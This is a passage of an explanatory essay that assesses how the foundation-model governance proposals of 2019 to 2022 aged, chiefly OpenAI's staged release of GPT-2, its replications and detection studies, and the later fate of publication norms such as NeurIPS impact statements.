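# How well the foundation-model governance proposals of 2019 to 2022 aged

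## What was proposed between 2019 and 2022, and how can it be judged now?

A foundation model is a large AI model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks by its developer or anyone else with the right access. Today's chatbots and coding agents run on foundation models. Between 2019 and 2022, before any law dealt specifically with such models, developers and researchers proposed voluntary measures for governing them: short standard documents to accompany each model, staged releases, outside audits, shared expectations about what to publish, controlled access over the internet, and a board to advise on which outside researchers should get access. Many of the proposers worked for the companies that would have had to carry out the measures. By December 2026, enough time has passed to check much of what they were guessing about.

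### Models, weights and access

Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues at Stanford University introduced the term "foundation model" in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). They chose the word "foundation" because such a model is unfinished by itself and serves as the base for many others. Training usually starts with a task that needs no human labelling. The AI company OpenAI trained GPT-2, a language model it announced in February 2019, only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), GPT-2 also picked up the beginnings of translation, summarization and question answering without being trained for them. These models are awkward to govern because developers find out what a model can do after they have built it, and because, as Bommasani and colleagues stress, a flaw in one model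 passes to every product built on it.

Training produces a very long list of numbers, called weights. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion of them, and its 2020 successor GPT-3 had 175 billion. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, copy it and train it further, and further training can remove whatever restraints the developer put in. Shevlane (2022) points out in *Structured Access* that the weights are both information and a tool. A developer can release the weights, or it can keep them and let people use the model in limited ways.

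Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own or rented computers. After that, the developer cannot see what they do with it or take it back. The weights of a closed model stay with the developer. If outsiders can use the model at all, they do so through hosted access, which means using an app or a programming interface (API) while the model runs on the developer's servers. Hosted access lets the developer refuse requests, watch for abuse, suspend accounts and withdraw an ability that turns out to do harm, but outsiders can study only what the interface allows.

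Releases are less clear-cut in practice. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, counts six levels between fully closed and fully open. Downloading a model is of little use to people whose computers can't run it, and the largest models are far too big for home computers. Hosting a model also doesn't guarantee that its weights stay private. In 2022, Stability AI opened hosted access to its image generator Stable Diffusion, intending to release the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

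### The situation in early 2019

Very few organisations trained models of this kind. Even two years later, Bommasani and colleagues found that companies did almost all of the work. The large companies included Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Huawei, and the start-ups included OpenAI and AI21 Labs. The notable exception was AI2, a non-profit institute.

These companies drew on a research field that increasingly shared its work openly. Researchers commonly released code and data with their papers, and anyone could download Google's language model BERT. OpenAI broke with this practice when it withheld the full GPT-2 for fear of misuse. *GPT-2 Kickstarted the Conversation about Publication Norms in the AI Research Community*, from CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, ranks the resulting argument as the year's most attention-grabbing in AI governance. Laboratories had withheld results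 before, but Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, explained in an interview on the day of the announcement, 80,000 Hours' *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*, that this time the laboratory had publicly given misuse as its reason in order to start a debate.

Legislators had barely begun. In the same interview Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, could point to a US Senate bill against malicious uses of synthetic images, which was much narrower than a law on general-purpose models. Companies had ethics principles instead. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), Brundage, Avin and colleagues objected that these principles were not binding and that outsiders often could not tell whether a company followed its own. Other fields had had longer to prepare. In *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics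 and civil-society groups, contrasted AI with biosecurity and cybersecurity, where researchers have established procedures for publishing dangerous information.

*The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms*, by Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, describes how differently developers were releasing their models by 2022. Meta and two collaborative projects, EleutherAI and BigScience, favoured open release. OpenAI gave the public access only through an API, Microsoft gave access to selected academics, and for their largest models Google and DeepMind had released only papers.

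### The proposals

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, almost all of them at Google, proposed model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) and presented the idea at a conference in January 2019. The joint practices come from OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022), a statement by three companies that offered language models through APIs.

| Date | Proposal | Author | What they asked for | Of whom |
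|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | Model cards | Mitchell and colleagues | A one- to two-page record of a model's intended uses, test results by group, and limits | Anyone releasing a trained model |
| February 2019 | Staged release | OpenAI | Release in steps, with time between them to study the effects | OpenAI itself, as an example to other developers |
| April 2020 | Verification and audit mechanisms | Brundage and colleagues | Ten measures to let outsiders check developers' claims, among them third-party audits | Developers, standards bodies, academia, funders |
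| May 2021 | Publication norms | Partnership on AI | Thought about harmful consequences before and during publication | Researchers, research leaders, conferences and journals |
| 2022 | Structured access | Shevlane | Use of models under controls, without the means to copy or alter them | Developers, possibly with regulators |
| May 2022 | Review board | Liang and colleagues | A board to advise on which researchers get access to which models | Developers and outside researchers |
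| June 2022 | Joint deployment practices | Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs | Enforced usage rules, testing, and documentation of known weaknesses | Providers of large language models |

Governments had only a small role in these proposals. In its 2019 announcement, OpenAI suggested that governments monitor the spread and capabilities of AI systems, and Brundage and colleagues wanted public funders to buy computing power for academics. Nearly everything else depended on developers choosing to cooperate, as the proposers knew. Brundage and colleagues conceded that checking claims would not be enough without oversight agencies to align developers' incentives with the public interest. Under the Stanford plan, the developer would sit on the board that reviewed each request and would also make the final decision. The only penalty for ignoring the board's advice would be publicity.

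### Four tests

Asking whether a proposal aged well runs together several questions, and they can have different answers.

It is hard to tell whether a proposal was adopted, because names spread more widely than the practices they first described. In 2019 staged release meant publishing the weights of smaller models first and the full model last. *Staged release*, a later post on the subject, says the term has since become vaguer. Model cards raise the same difficulty. Mitchell and colleagues wanted a page or two, with results broken down by characteristics such as age, sex and skin type. A developer that publishes a long document without that breakdown has adopted a different practice, perhaps a better one, under a similar name.

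Each proposal has to be judged against the purpose its proposers gave at the time, which may be more modest than the one people remember. OpenAI wanted staged release to give people time to assess the models, discuss them and look at the effects after each step. Whether anybody used that time therefore matters more than whether a spammer eventually got hold of GPT-2. Structured access has an aim that is harder to achieve. Shevlane wanted to keep dangerous capabilities from becoming widely accessible at all, and another developer can defeat that aim by giving away an equivalent model, even if the original controls work perfectly.

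One way to judge a proposal is to check whether its assumptions held. The assumptions that matter concern who would build the models, what the models would be able to do, and how fast an ability would spread from the first developer to others (diffusion). Writers of the period were specific enough about all three to be checked. Bommasani and colleagues expected the barrier to entry to keep rising until even start-ups found it hard to compete with the big technology companies, and they thought the gap between private and open models would probably stay large or grow. In 2019 OpenAI listed the misuses it feared: misleading news, impersonation, abusive or faked posts, spam and phishing. The list did not include breaking into computers by exploiting software flaws, or biological misuse. On diffusion, OpenAI accepted that some researchers could already reproduce GPT-2 and counted on there being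 few of them at first.

The hardest of the four questions is whether events would have differed without the proposal, because nobody can observe the alternative. If a feared harm never came, the precaution may have worked or the danger may never have existed, and the outcome looks the same either way. It helps to ask whether the developer had another reason to act as it did, and whether similar ideas were already in circulation. OpenAI put GPT-3 behind an API partly out of concern about disinformation and partly, as Shevlane notes, for commercial reasons. A company that sells access has reason to guard its weights whatever it thinks about safety. Mitchell and colleagues cite datasheets, data statements, nutrition labels and factsheets, all then recent schemes for documenting the data behind a model. Some form of documentation would probably have spread even without model cards.

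A proposal's effects should be judged separately from its assumptions, because a sound proposal can rest on a wrong forecast. About two years after the API opened in June 2020, OpenAI's *Language model safety and misuse* reported that misuse often took different forms from the ones the company had feared most. This counts against the forecast but not against hosted access, since a developer that can monitor use and close accounts can respond to abuse it never predicted. A proposal can also fail even when its forecast is right. Researchers at Microsoft correctly worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would often produce offensive text, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce any text at all. Shevlane concludes that this solved nothing. The chatbot was unusable without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online had the complete system.

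### Judging with the answers in hand

Hindsight bias is the tendency to believe, after learning how something turned out, that it was more predictable than it was. A related habit is judging a decision by its result. Suppose a danger has a one-in-ten chance of occurring and a cheap precaution would prevent it. Taking the precaution is sensible, but nine times out of ten it will look like a waste.

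Hindsight can make OpenAI's caution in releasing GPT-2 in 2019 look either silly or prophetic, and both judgments are unfair. By 2024 a model of GPT-2's class cost around $20 to train from scratch, according to Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, and the caution looks silly if judged by that figure. It may look prophetic given what language models have since learned to do, but the decision concerned one model and a short list of misuses. OpenAI's own claims were more modest than either judgment suggests. It called the decision an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today".

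Forecasts without dates make matters worse, because any that haven't come true can be called early. Clark (2024), by then at the AI company Anthropic, looked back at GPT-2 in *Import AI 375*. In the passage that Willison quotes, Clark holds that well-grounded forecasts of AI risk will come true at some point, but that forecasters have a poor record on when, at what scale and how severely. Those details are most of what matters for policy, since a restriction imposed ten years too soon needlessly limits an activity for ten years. Clark co-wrote the 2019 announcement and so isn't a neutral witness, though the admission goes against Clark's own interest.

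The best protection against hindsight is what people wrote and said before they knew the outcome. In the interview on release day, Brundage identified facts about AI that one could be fairly confident of, such as how easy it is to copy a trained system. A proposal that rests on such a fact deserves more credit than one that depended on a particular model becoming dangerous in a particular year. Clark later came to a similar preference. The extract in *GPT2 Five Years On* recommends a couple of ideas that are good in all futures over a confident bet on one future, and it names the 2019 call for government monitoring as an idea that still holds. In *Import AI 405*, Clark (2025) described the rest of that advocacy as useful whether powerful AI arrives soon or late. However, measures of this sort are easy to vindicate partly because they require so little.

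Liang and colleagues instead argued in 2022 for a process that could decide case by case as the models changed, citing "our poor ability to forecast the future". The review board was meant to provide that process. Such a board doesn't need a correct forecast of what models will do, but it does need developers to take part.

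## Did the staged release of GPT-2 work?

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 depended on other developers holding back too, because OpenAI could not stop them from training a copy. Enough of them held back to delay the spread of comparable models by several months. OpenAI and its partners used those months to produce some useful research, but little of it seems to have changed what OpenAI did next.

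### What OpenAI held back

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI published a paper on GPT-2, the code for generating text with it, and the smallest of four versions of the model. It withheld the three larger versions, the training data and the training code.

The phrase "too dangerous to release", often attributed to OpenAI, does not appear in its announcement of GPT-2. OpenAI withheld the full model because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology", called its release of the small model "an experiment in responsible disclosure", and promised to discuss the strategy again in six months. Journalists used stronger language, as the MIT Technology Review headline *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) suggests.

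OpenAI's worry about misuse seems to have been sincere, but it was not the only motive for withholding GPT-2. *Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford thesis, reconstructs the decision from interviews. A senior member of OpenAI remembered colleagues urging the company not to release the model before the US midterm elections of November 2018, and sitting in an airport that winter generating alarmingly good fake news about Brexit. The same person said that withholding the model was also symbolic. OpenAI expected that publication habits would have to change within a few years and wanted to start early, at a time when many people would see the change as a joke. A Google blog post in January 2019 gave OpenAI a reason to hurry. It listed generating long, realistic articles among the exciting uses of a related system, and OpenAI's staff wanted to frame the subject before anyone else did.

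### Four releases in nine months

OpenAI did not call this staged release at first. The February announcement contained no promise to publish the full model, and the term arrived only with an update in May. After that, a larger version followed every three months or so. The table gives sizes in parameters, which is another word for weights. (OpenAI originally put the three smaller versions at 117, 345 and 762 million, and later gave slightly higher counts.)

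| 2019 | Version released | Released with it | Comparable models from other groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Paper and code for generating text | |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four versions, and a simple detector | Smaller versions of Grover |
| August | 774 million | First version of a report, and a template agreement for sharing models | OpenGPT-2, 1.5 billion |
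| September | | | Largest version of Grover; Salesforce's CTRL, 1.6 billion |
| November | 1.5 billion | Better detector and an updated report | |

OpenAI released the versions of GPT-2 from smallest to largest, treating size as a rough measure of risk because larger versions wrote coherent text more reliably. It intended to consider how people used each version when deciding whether to release the next larger one.

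Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) add in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's report on the episode, that the delay would give researchers and the public time to adapt. In the post accompanying the final release, OpenAI wrote that it also intended the staged release to serve as a worked example for other developers.

### What the monitoring could see

OpenAI's staff monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns. They found people talking about misusing GPT-2 who showed little understanding of machine learning, and this talk had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attribute the talk to press coverage of the February announcement, so OpenAI's warning had attracted some of the interest its staff were monitoring. By November they had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and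 phishing, but had found nobody writing code for it and no actual cases.

Monitoring forums detects only people who discuss their plans publicly. The report sorts potential abusers by skill and resources, and acknowledges that the most capable, such as groups working for states, were the most likely to have the means to misuse the model and the hardest to observe. OpenAI left dealing with them to governments and specialist security companies. It knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models, but did not say which governments or what they had tried.

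The method also had a flaw that better surveillance would not have fixed. Until November only OpenAI and its partners had the full GPT-2, so the forums could reveal only what people did with smaller versions. The absence of misuse of a model that becomes incoherent after a paragraph is weak evidence that people would not misuse one that stays coherent for longer. OpenAI watched the 774-million-parameter version, the closest substitute, for just eleven weeks before publishing the full one.

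### Detectors and propaganda

The detection research produced clearer results, most of them discouraging. OpenAI's first detector only compared how often words and pairs of words occurred. It was 88% accurate on texts from the smallest version and 74% accurate on texts from the largest, where guessing would be 50% accurate. By November OpenAI had a detector that was about 95% accurate on the largest version, but in August it had estimated that a working system would need 99.9% or more.

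A detector that is right 95% of the time about both synthetic and human posts can still be wrong about most of the posts it flags. If one post in a hundred on a website is synthetic, then out of 10,000 posts it would catch 95 of the 100 synthetic ones and wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 human ones, so about five in six of its flags would be false. Detection was also easy to evade. When OpenAI trained GPT-2 further on Amazon reviews, the accuracy of a method that used the original GPT-2 as the detector fell from around 84% to 76%.

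Four outside institutions worked with the unreleased versions under a legal agreement. The University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how further training affects detection. Both projects were still under way when OpenAI published the full model, so the findings that could inform the decision to publish came from the other two institutions.

At the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, Newhouse, Blazakis and McGuffie tested whether extremists could use GPT-2 to produce propaganda. They trained four copies of the model, one each on manifestos by white-supremacist killers, speeches by the leader of the Islamic State, anarchist writings, and Marxist-Leninist writings. They then had each copy complete the phrase "The greatest danger facing the world today is" about fifty times. The results used the vocabulary of their sources and mostly clustered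 by ideology, though at one point the white-supremacist copy produced a call for the destruction of Christianity before returning to attacks on Islam. In a small test, an existing detector missed most of these texts. But it almost never mistook human writing for synthetic, so even a few flagged posts from one account would be grounds for suspicion. The researchers had not yet shown the texts to human readers, and they had no evidence on whether the texts would recruit anybody.

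### Did readers believe it?

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain of Politiwatch, a privacy group, tested how credible readers found GPT-2's articles. They started with texts that a person had selected from the model's output, as a propagandist would. In one group, 72% of readers found the synthetic articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles.

Their next experiment used no human editor. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger versions, all from the opening sentence of one New York Times article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program removed stray advertisements and similar irrelevant text. For each version, 200 people recruited online each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain combined the answers into a score from 1 to 10.

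The 355-million-parameter version averaged 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant, though the full model's best stories did somewhat better. Many readers noticed mistakes and explained them away, but one objected that a story made no sense because it described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Several suspected fake news, but none suggested that the author wasn't human.

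These scores are only a rough guide, because they come from a single news story and a sample that was better educated and more Democratic than the country. A more important limit is that people can believe a story without changing their views. *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (Kreps, McCain and Brundage, 2020), the peer-reviewed version, reports that reading the synthetic stories did little to change people's views on policy. (Brundage worked for OpenAI, which the paper discloses.) Kreps and McCain did not find this reassuring. In Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times*, they argued that propagandists often want to entrench opinions or produce so much noise that people stop listening, and that cheap text would help with both.

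### Did the research affect the releases?

OpenAI used the time for risk analysis, as it had said it would, but it is hard to find a decision that the analysis changed. In August, OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version in the same post where it wrote that the Cornell and Grover results made it more cautious about releasing language models. In November, it wrote that the small gap between the two largest versions made it "more inclined to release" the last one.

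Comparing each version only with the one before makes that conclusion likely. Several small steps can add up to a large one, and OpenAI had already made the bigger jump in credibility, from 355 to 774 million parameters. The spread of other people's models also contributed to the final decision, as the senior member of OpenAI admitted to Shevlane. By then, language models larger than GPT-2 were already public, and OpenAI explained that it had stuck to its plan in order to provide a test case of a complete staged release.

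In OpenAI's defence, research that finds little danger should lead to release. The company had said in August that a partner's findings or abuse of the 774-million-parameter version could still change the plan, and neither gave it a strong reason to stop. But the procedure was never tested against bad news, where it would matter most, so nobody learned whether OpenAI would have stopped the releases or whether stopping would have achieved anything with copies already online.

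### The copies

Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success. He estimates that a malicious actor had to wait about four to seven months to download a model similar to the full GPT-2. Much of this delay was due to the cost of training. The computing for one training run cost roughly $25,000 to $50,000, which most hobbyists couldn't afford but a company, or a student with a sponsor, easily could.

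Grover came first. Rowan Zellers and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI trained it on news articles so that it would write fake ones, and trained detectors alongside it. They started in April and published in late May. Readers rated Grover's propaganda as more trustworthy than propaganda written by people. The team initially published only the smaller versions, as OpenAI had, but unlike OpenAI it published the training code. It also sent the largest version to researchers who asked for it by email, and Zellers vetted them by searching for their names on Google. In September the team published the largest version, reasoning that doing so would cause little harm now that other large models were available.

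The legal site Lawfare attributes Grover's gradual release partly to OpenAI's argument. But Zellers told Shevlane that he thought his detectors were a good enough defence for the time being and was not worried about the model, though he had heard that some colleagues were and didn't want to "rub people the wrong way". Grover also undermined the idea of staging releases by model size. Because of its training data, it wrote convincing fake news more reliably than GPT-2, so a Grover model did not carry the same risk as a GPT-2 model of the same size.

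In June Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, announced that he had reproduced the full GPT-2 and would publish it on 1 July unless someone changed his mind. Jack Clark and two of GPT-2's creators spent about an hour on a call with him, explaining how people might abuse it. Leahy found them open and respectful but still intended to publish. Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the safety of very advanced AI, then told him that releasing this model probably wouldn't do much harm, but that researchers needed to get used to letting each other take their time before somebody built a more dangerous one. Leahy agreed at once and kept his copy private, because he did not want to become the famous example of someone breaking that norm.

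*The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a forum post about the episode, points out that Leahy's copy was weaker than the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could already download. His decision not to release it therefore protected nobody from GPT-2. It did show that argument could persuade someone with no ties to OpenAI, though he had publicly asked people to argue with him.

On 20 August OpenAI wrote that more than five groups had told it they had replicated GPT-2, but that nobody had publicly released a model of the full size. Two days later Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, students at Brown University, put OpenGPT-2 online without asking first. It generally scored slightly worse than the full GPT-2 and better than the 774-million-parameter version on standard measures of language prediction. Google had given the students free computing worth $500,000, but they wasted most of it, because the first of the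 ten models they trained was the best. Gokaslan told Shevlane that a patient person could have done it for under $10,000.

CTRL, from the software company Salesforce, followed in September. It was slightly larger than GPT-2 and easier to steer. For instance, a user could ask for text in the style of a Reddit forum for conspiracy theories. Its developers discussed the release with Partnership on AI but never contacted OpenAI's policy team.

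### The dispute of 2019

Most of the early complaints were about publicity. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, Howard (2019) described a mostly negative reaction among academics who work on language, who thought the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to create hype. Packt Hub, a technology news site, reprinted a post in which the researcher Mark Riedl called the episode a triple win for OpenAI, which had done good work, inflated its reputation by hiding it, and got to talk about saving the world. CSET found that people in AI policy viewed the decision much more favourably, even those who thought GPT-2 itself was not especially risky.

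OpenAI never denied wanting attention, since it had set out to start a debate. Shevlane adds that a laboratory can hardly warn about a new ability without also taking credit for it, and many academics already felt that companies took too much credit. The worries inside OpenAI in 2018 and the months of research that came after make it hard to believe the charge that publicity was the only motive. But OpenAI could have kept quiet if it had cared only about misuse.

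Critics also made the more practical complaint that withholding GPT-2 hindered research. Anima Anandkumar, another researcher, accused OpenAI of thwarting reproducibility, and some researchers were annoyed that journalists got to try the full model before they did. Zellers and Cohen both thought secrecy hindered defenders more than attackers. They argued that the best tool for spotting synthetic text is the kind of model that wrote it, so people building detectors needed GPT-2 itself.

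OpenAI had two answers. The first was its partnerships, but there were only four, so nearly all researchers had the same access as the general public. The second was the collection of sample texts it published in May, which was a stronger answer than its critics allowed. Solaiman and colleagues built their most accurate detector on RoBERTa, a model with a different design that does not generate text, and it beat a detector of equal capacity built on GPT-2. Training it required examples of GPT-2's output, preferably from the largest version, and the samples provided them. But defenders could not learn from the samples what an attacker might produce after training the full model further, which was the method that worked best against detectors.

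Another objection was that GPT-2 was too easy to copy for withholding it to achieve anything. An assistant professor at New York University told the press that one person with enough computing power could do it in a month or two. But OpenAI had hoped only to limit early copying. What followed partly supports both sides, since several groups reproduced the model within six months but most did not publish it.

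The decision also had defenders outside OpenAI. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* argued that fake media had never been easier to produce, and that AI research could not continue sustainably unless developers considered how people might misuse what they released.

### Time to adapt, and an example to follow

Researchers adapted somewhat in 2019. One group built a tool, GLTR, that highlights suspiciously predictable words, and it raised untrained readers' success at spotting synthetic text from 54% to 72%. It is unclear how much of this work would have happened without the delay. There is hardly any sign that the public became more sceptical, as OpenAI had hoped. The Cornell readers still made excuses for the errors they found. In the Brookings article, Kreps and McCain credited the delay with allowing OpenAI to monitor use and set up safeguards. However,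 OpenAI had given Kreps early access to GPT-2, and the main technical safeguard, detection, was not yet accurate enough to work alone.

The hope of setting an example came closest to being fulfilled, at least among companies. Hugging Face, a start-up that built chatbots at the time, said it would not release a larger model until OpenAI did. AI21 Labs followed the same schedule, though it said it thought the fake-news risk was overemphasised. The chip maker NVIDIA trained an 8.3-billion-parameter model and published the code without the weights. In early 2020 Google and Microsoft each announced a large language model and kept the weights private.

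Their reasons varied, and some are known only second-hand. A Hugging Face employee told Shevlane that publishing first would have been unfair to OpenAI, whose work Hugging Face had borrowed. A senior OpenAI staff member said that NVIDIA feared bad press and Microsoft worried about generated text, but Shevlane could not interview the people who built the withheld models. He thinks organizational structure mattered as much as conviction. A company can review its employees' papers and block one, while a university has little power to stop a researcher who wants to publish.

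Chip Huyen, an engineer at NVIDIA, told MIT Technology Review that staged release had not been particularly useful for a model so easy to copy, but had value as an example because people would now see it as an option. Clark defended the decision in the same article, arguing that the field would one day need many historical examples of handling risky research, and that somebody had to create them if none existed. OpenAI did not repeat the staged release with GPT-3 and instead put the model behind an API.

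### Did withholding provoke the copying?

In 2024 Clark concluded that the slow release had partly backfired. He said people saw OpenAI depart from a norm and wanted to correct that, so they built and gave away their own versions, including CTRL, OpenGPT-2 and Grover. He suspected that there would have been fewer replications if OpenAI had simply published the model, because fewer people would have wanted to "prove us wrong".

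Leahy's testimony fits this. He told Shevlane that OpenAI had turned GPT-2 into "a myth", that he saw the company as a big entity hoarding information, and that reproducing something scary was much cooler than reproducing something ordinary. Gokaslan and Cohen said in the title of their announcement that they had replicated GPT-2 "Because You Can Too", and presented the project as a test of OpenAI's strategy.

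The same interviews suggest a more mundane explanation than a grudge against OpenAI, which is that Google and NVIDIA wanted more people to train large models on their hardware. Leahy had all but given up for lack of hardware when Google's cloud computing team offered him a far more powerful system. The same team helped the Grover, OpenGPT-2 and CTRL projects. According to Gokaslan, GPT-2 was good advertising for Google's chips, because for a while it was much easier to train such a model on them than on NVIDIA's. Google's team asked the Brown students to publish quietly, to avoid headlines about Google handing out dangerous computing power. NVIDIA then released training code for its own hardware.

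Probably no evidence from 2019 can separate the two causes. Clark's prediction that open release would have led to fewer replications is probably right, but it would be right even if nobody had felt provoked, since few people rebuild a model they can download. A fairer comparison would be with a similar model that its developer quietly withheld. The Google and Microsoft models of early 2020 come closest, but they were larger and came later, so a difference in the number of replications would prove little. Motives were also mixed within a single person, since Leahy needed both the provocation and the free hardware.

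The number of copies is a poor measure of whether withholding backfired. If OpenAI had published everything in February 2019, anyone could have had the full GPT-2 that day. Even with the counterreaction, the public waited until August for a rough equivalent. Resentment may have shortened the delay, but it could not have made GPT-2 spread faster than an immediate full release would have. Clark's point would count against the decision only if the resentment had outlasted GPT-2 and pushed people to copy later, more capable models, but the three systems he names are all of GPT-2's generation.

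## What became of the release norms proposed after GPT-2?

Most of the publication norms that researchers proposed after GPT-2 never took hold among the companies that build the largest foundation models. Those companies moved to hosted access instead, which lasted because it both made money and limited misuse. Two developers that gave their weights only to approved people lost control of the weights within two weeks. Since 2023, the main promises about dangerous models have come from individual companies, in published policies called safety frameworks.

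### Advice on what to publish

OpenAI ended its 2019 report on GPT-2 with three recommendations. Solaiman and colleagues wanted developers to work out principles for weighing harms against benefits before publication, because they had found this hard to do. They also wanted an easier way to let outsiders study a model's risks before release. OpenAI had negotiated each of its partnerships in detail, and they suggested vetting researchers once and then giving them several models on the same terms, though they noted that every extra partner made a leak or a hack more likely. Finally, they asked laboratories to talk to each other about unpublished work. OpenAI had announced GPT-2 without knowing whether other laboratories would soon publish something similar, and it later learned little about how far attempts to copy the model had got.

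In *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019) argued that researchers working on fake audio, video, images and text should decide what to release, when, and to whom, instead of treating release as a yes-or-no decision. For example, a developer might publish a paper without the model, wait until another group had replicated the work, or share everything with people who had passed an audit. Ovadya and Whittlestone took ideas from biology laboratories, which sort microorganisms into safety levels, and from computer security, where researchers warn a software maker about a flaw before they tell the public.

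Ovadya and Whittlestone argued that timing matters because access is hard to take back, an effect they called the access ratchet. Face2Face, a technique for changing a person's facial expressions in live video, had existed for three years without anyone turning it into an easy product, and its makers had not shared their code. Fake photographs were already more accessible, since new websites let anyone generate a realistic face without technical skill. Ovadya and Whittlestone also warned that publicity can give people ideas, as OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 apparently had. They accepted that developers who ignore a norm could gain a competitive edge, and their only response was that delay might still leave time to build defences.

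*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) argued that whether publication helps attackers or defenders more depends on the field. People on both sides of the GPT-2 dispute had drawn on computer security, where publishing a flaw often helps defenders. Attackers could probably have found the flaw anyway, programmers can often fix it within weeks, and the fix reaches many users automatically. But many misuses of AI exploit people's habits rather than their software. In one case, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone. A software update can't stop people from relying on voices to recognise each other.

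Shevlane and Dafoe suggested asking whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, whether they could use it, and whether anyone could build a defence and afford to spread it. Publication most helps people who have the skill to apply a result but couldn't have reached it alone. Releasing weights helps those who can't afford to train a model, while publishing a new idea helps experts who nearly had it. Shevlane and Dafoe also rejected the common excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, because if every group reasons that way, everyone publishes. Each group should instead choose the rule it would want the whole field to follow.

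"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" (2020) tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would often do more harm than good to security. It covered only deliberate misuse and set aside the other benefits of open research. Its conclusion also fits some abilities better than others. Delaying a release is more useful when a model can find software flaws, because companies can patch them. This was Anthropic's reasoning in 2026 when it gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations first.

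Partnership on AI turned the discussion into recommendations in 2021, two each for researchers, research leaders, and conferences and journals. It asked researchers to write about the consequences of their work, discuss them with colleagues, and report how much computing they used, which would help others estimate who could afford to copy it. It asked leaders to review risks early, while a project can still change, and to praise people who point them out. It asked conferences and journals to judge whether authors had thought seriously about consequences, and to use a separate process to decide whether a paper was too dangerous to publish. The effort was supposed to match the size of the advance, so a minor paper might need only a short statement and a citation.

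Partnership on AI had no consensus among researchers to build on. Some at its meetings thought the consequences of their work were not their job to consider, and others felt responsible but didn't know what to do.

### The NeurIPS experiment

NeurIPS, one of the world's largest AI conferences, had already tried a version of this. For its 2020 meeting, it required every paper to include a statement on the work's broader impact, good and bad. The organisers warned in the call for papers that they might reject a submission on ethical grounds whatever its scientific quality, as quoted in the forum post *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement*. The threat seems to have been weaker in practice. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2022) reports that NeurIPS could not reject a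 paper on ethical grounds alone until 2021.

*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted NeurIPS papers, which averaged 169 words each. Around 10% of papers effectively opted out, as NeurIPS allowed for very theoretical work, and the shortest statements read "Not applicable". A quarter of theory papers opted out, compared with 2% of applications papers. As one would expect given their incentive to get papers accepted, authors used more words associated with benefits than with harms.

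OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, the best-known foundation model in the collection, had the longest statement, at 4,337 words. So OpenAI did think about misuse at length. But the conference had no say in how the company released GPT-3, because it had started offering access to the model in June, six months before the conference met.

The experiment had some value. Ashurst and colleagues found some careful statements, and they point out that authors were writing them for the first time, with little guidance and few examples. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, studied older schemes, such as the boards that review research on human subjects, for lessons that might improve the requirement. NeurIPS changed the requirement without waiting to see whether authors would get better at writing the statements.

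In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist, with one question on whether authors had discussed negative effects on society. The organisers said that authors wanted more guidance and more flexibility. *Ethics Guidelines* (NeurIPS, 2021) described the change as consolidating the earlier effort, but many authors took it as permission to stop discussing impact. Liu and colleagues found such a discussion in only 32.9% of the 2021 papers. Their search for phrases such as "societal impact" could have missed some discussions, but they read a dozen of the remaining papers and found none. In a sample of 231 statements, authors proposed a way to reduce the harm in 11% and put one into practice in 2.2%. They often blamed possible harm on malicious users or biased data, over which they had no control.

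The checklist is still compulsory. NeurIPS (2026), in its *Main Track Handbook*, asks authors to consider negative effects but does not require a separate section on them. Under its code of ethics, authors should release a model with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards, such as requiring users to accept a code of conduct. NeurIPS can revoke a paper's publication if its authors break the code of ethics. But the code also encourages authors to make weights available for outside scrutiny, and authors must decide for themselves how to reconcile this with the safeguards.

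None of this gives NeurIPS much influence over the companies that matter most here. Partnership on AI noted in 2021 that AI research sometimes bypasses peer review. A graduate student needs conference papers to get a job, but a company can announce a model on its own website and sell access the same day.

### OpenAI sells access to GPT-3

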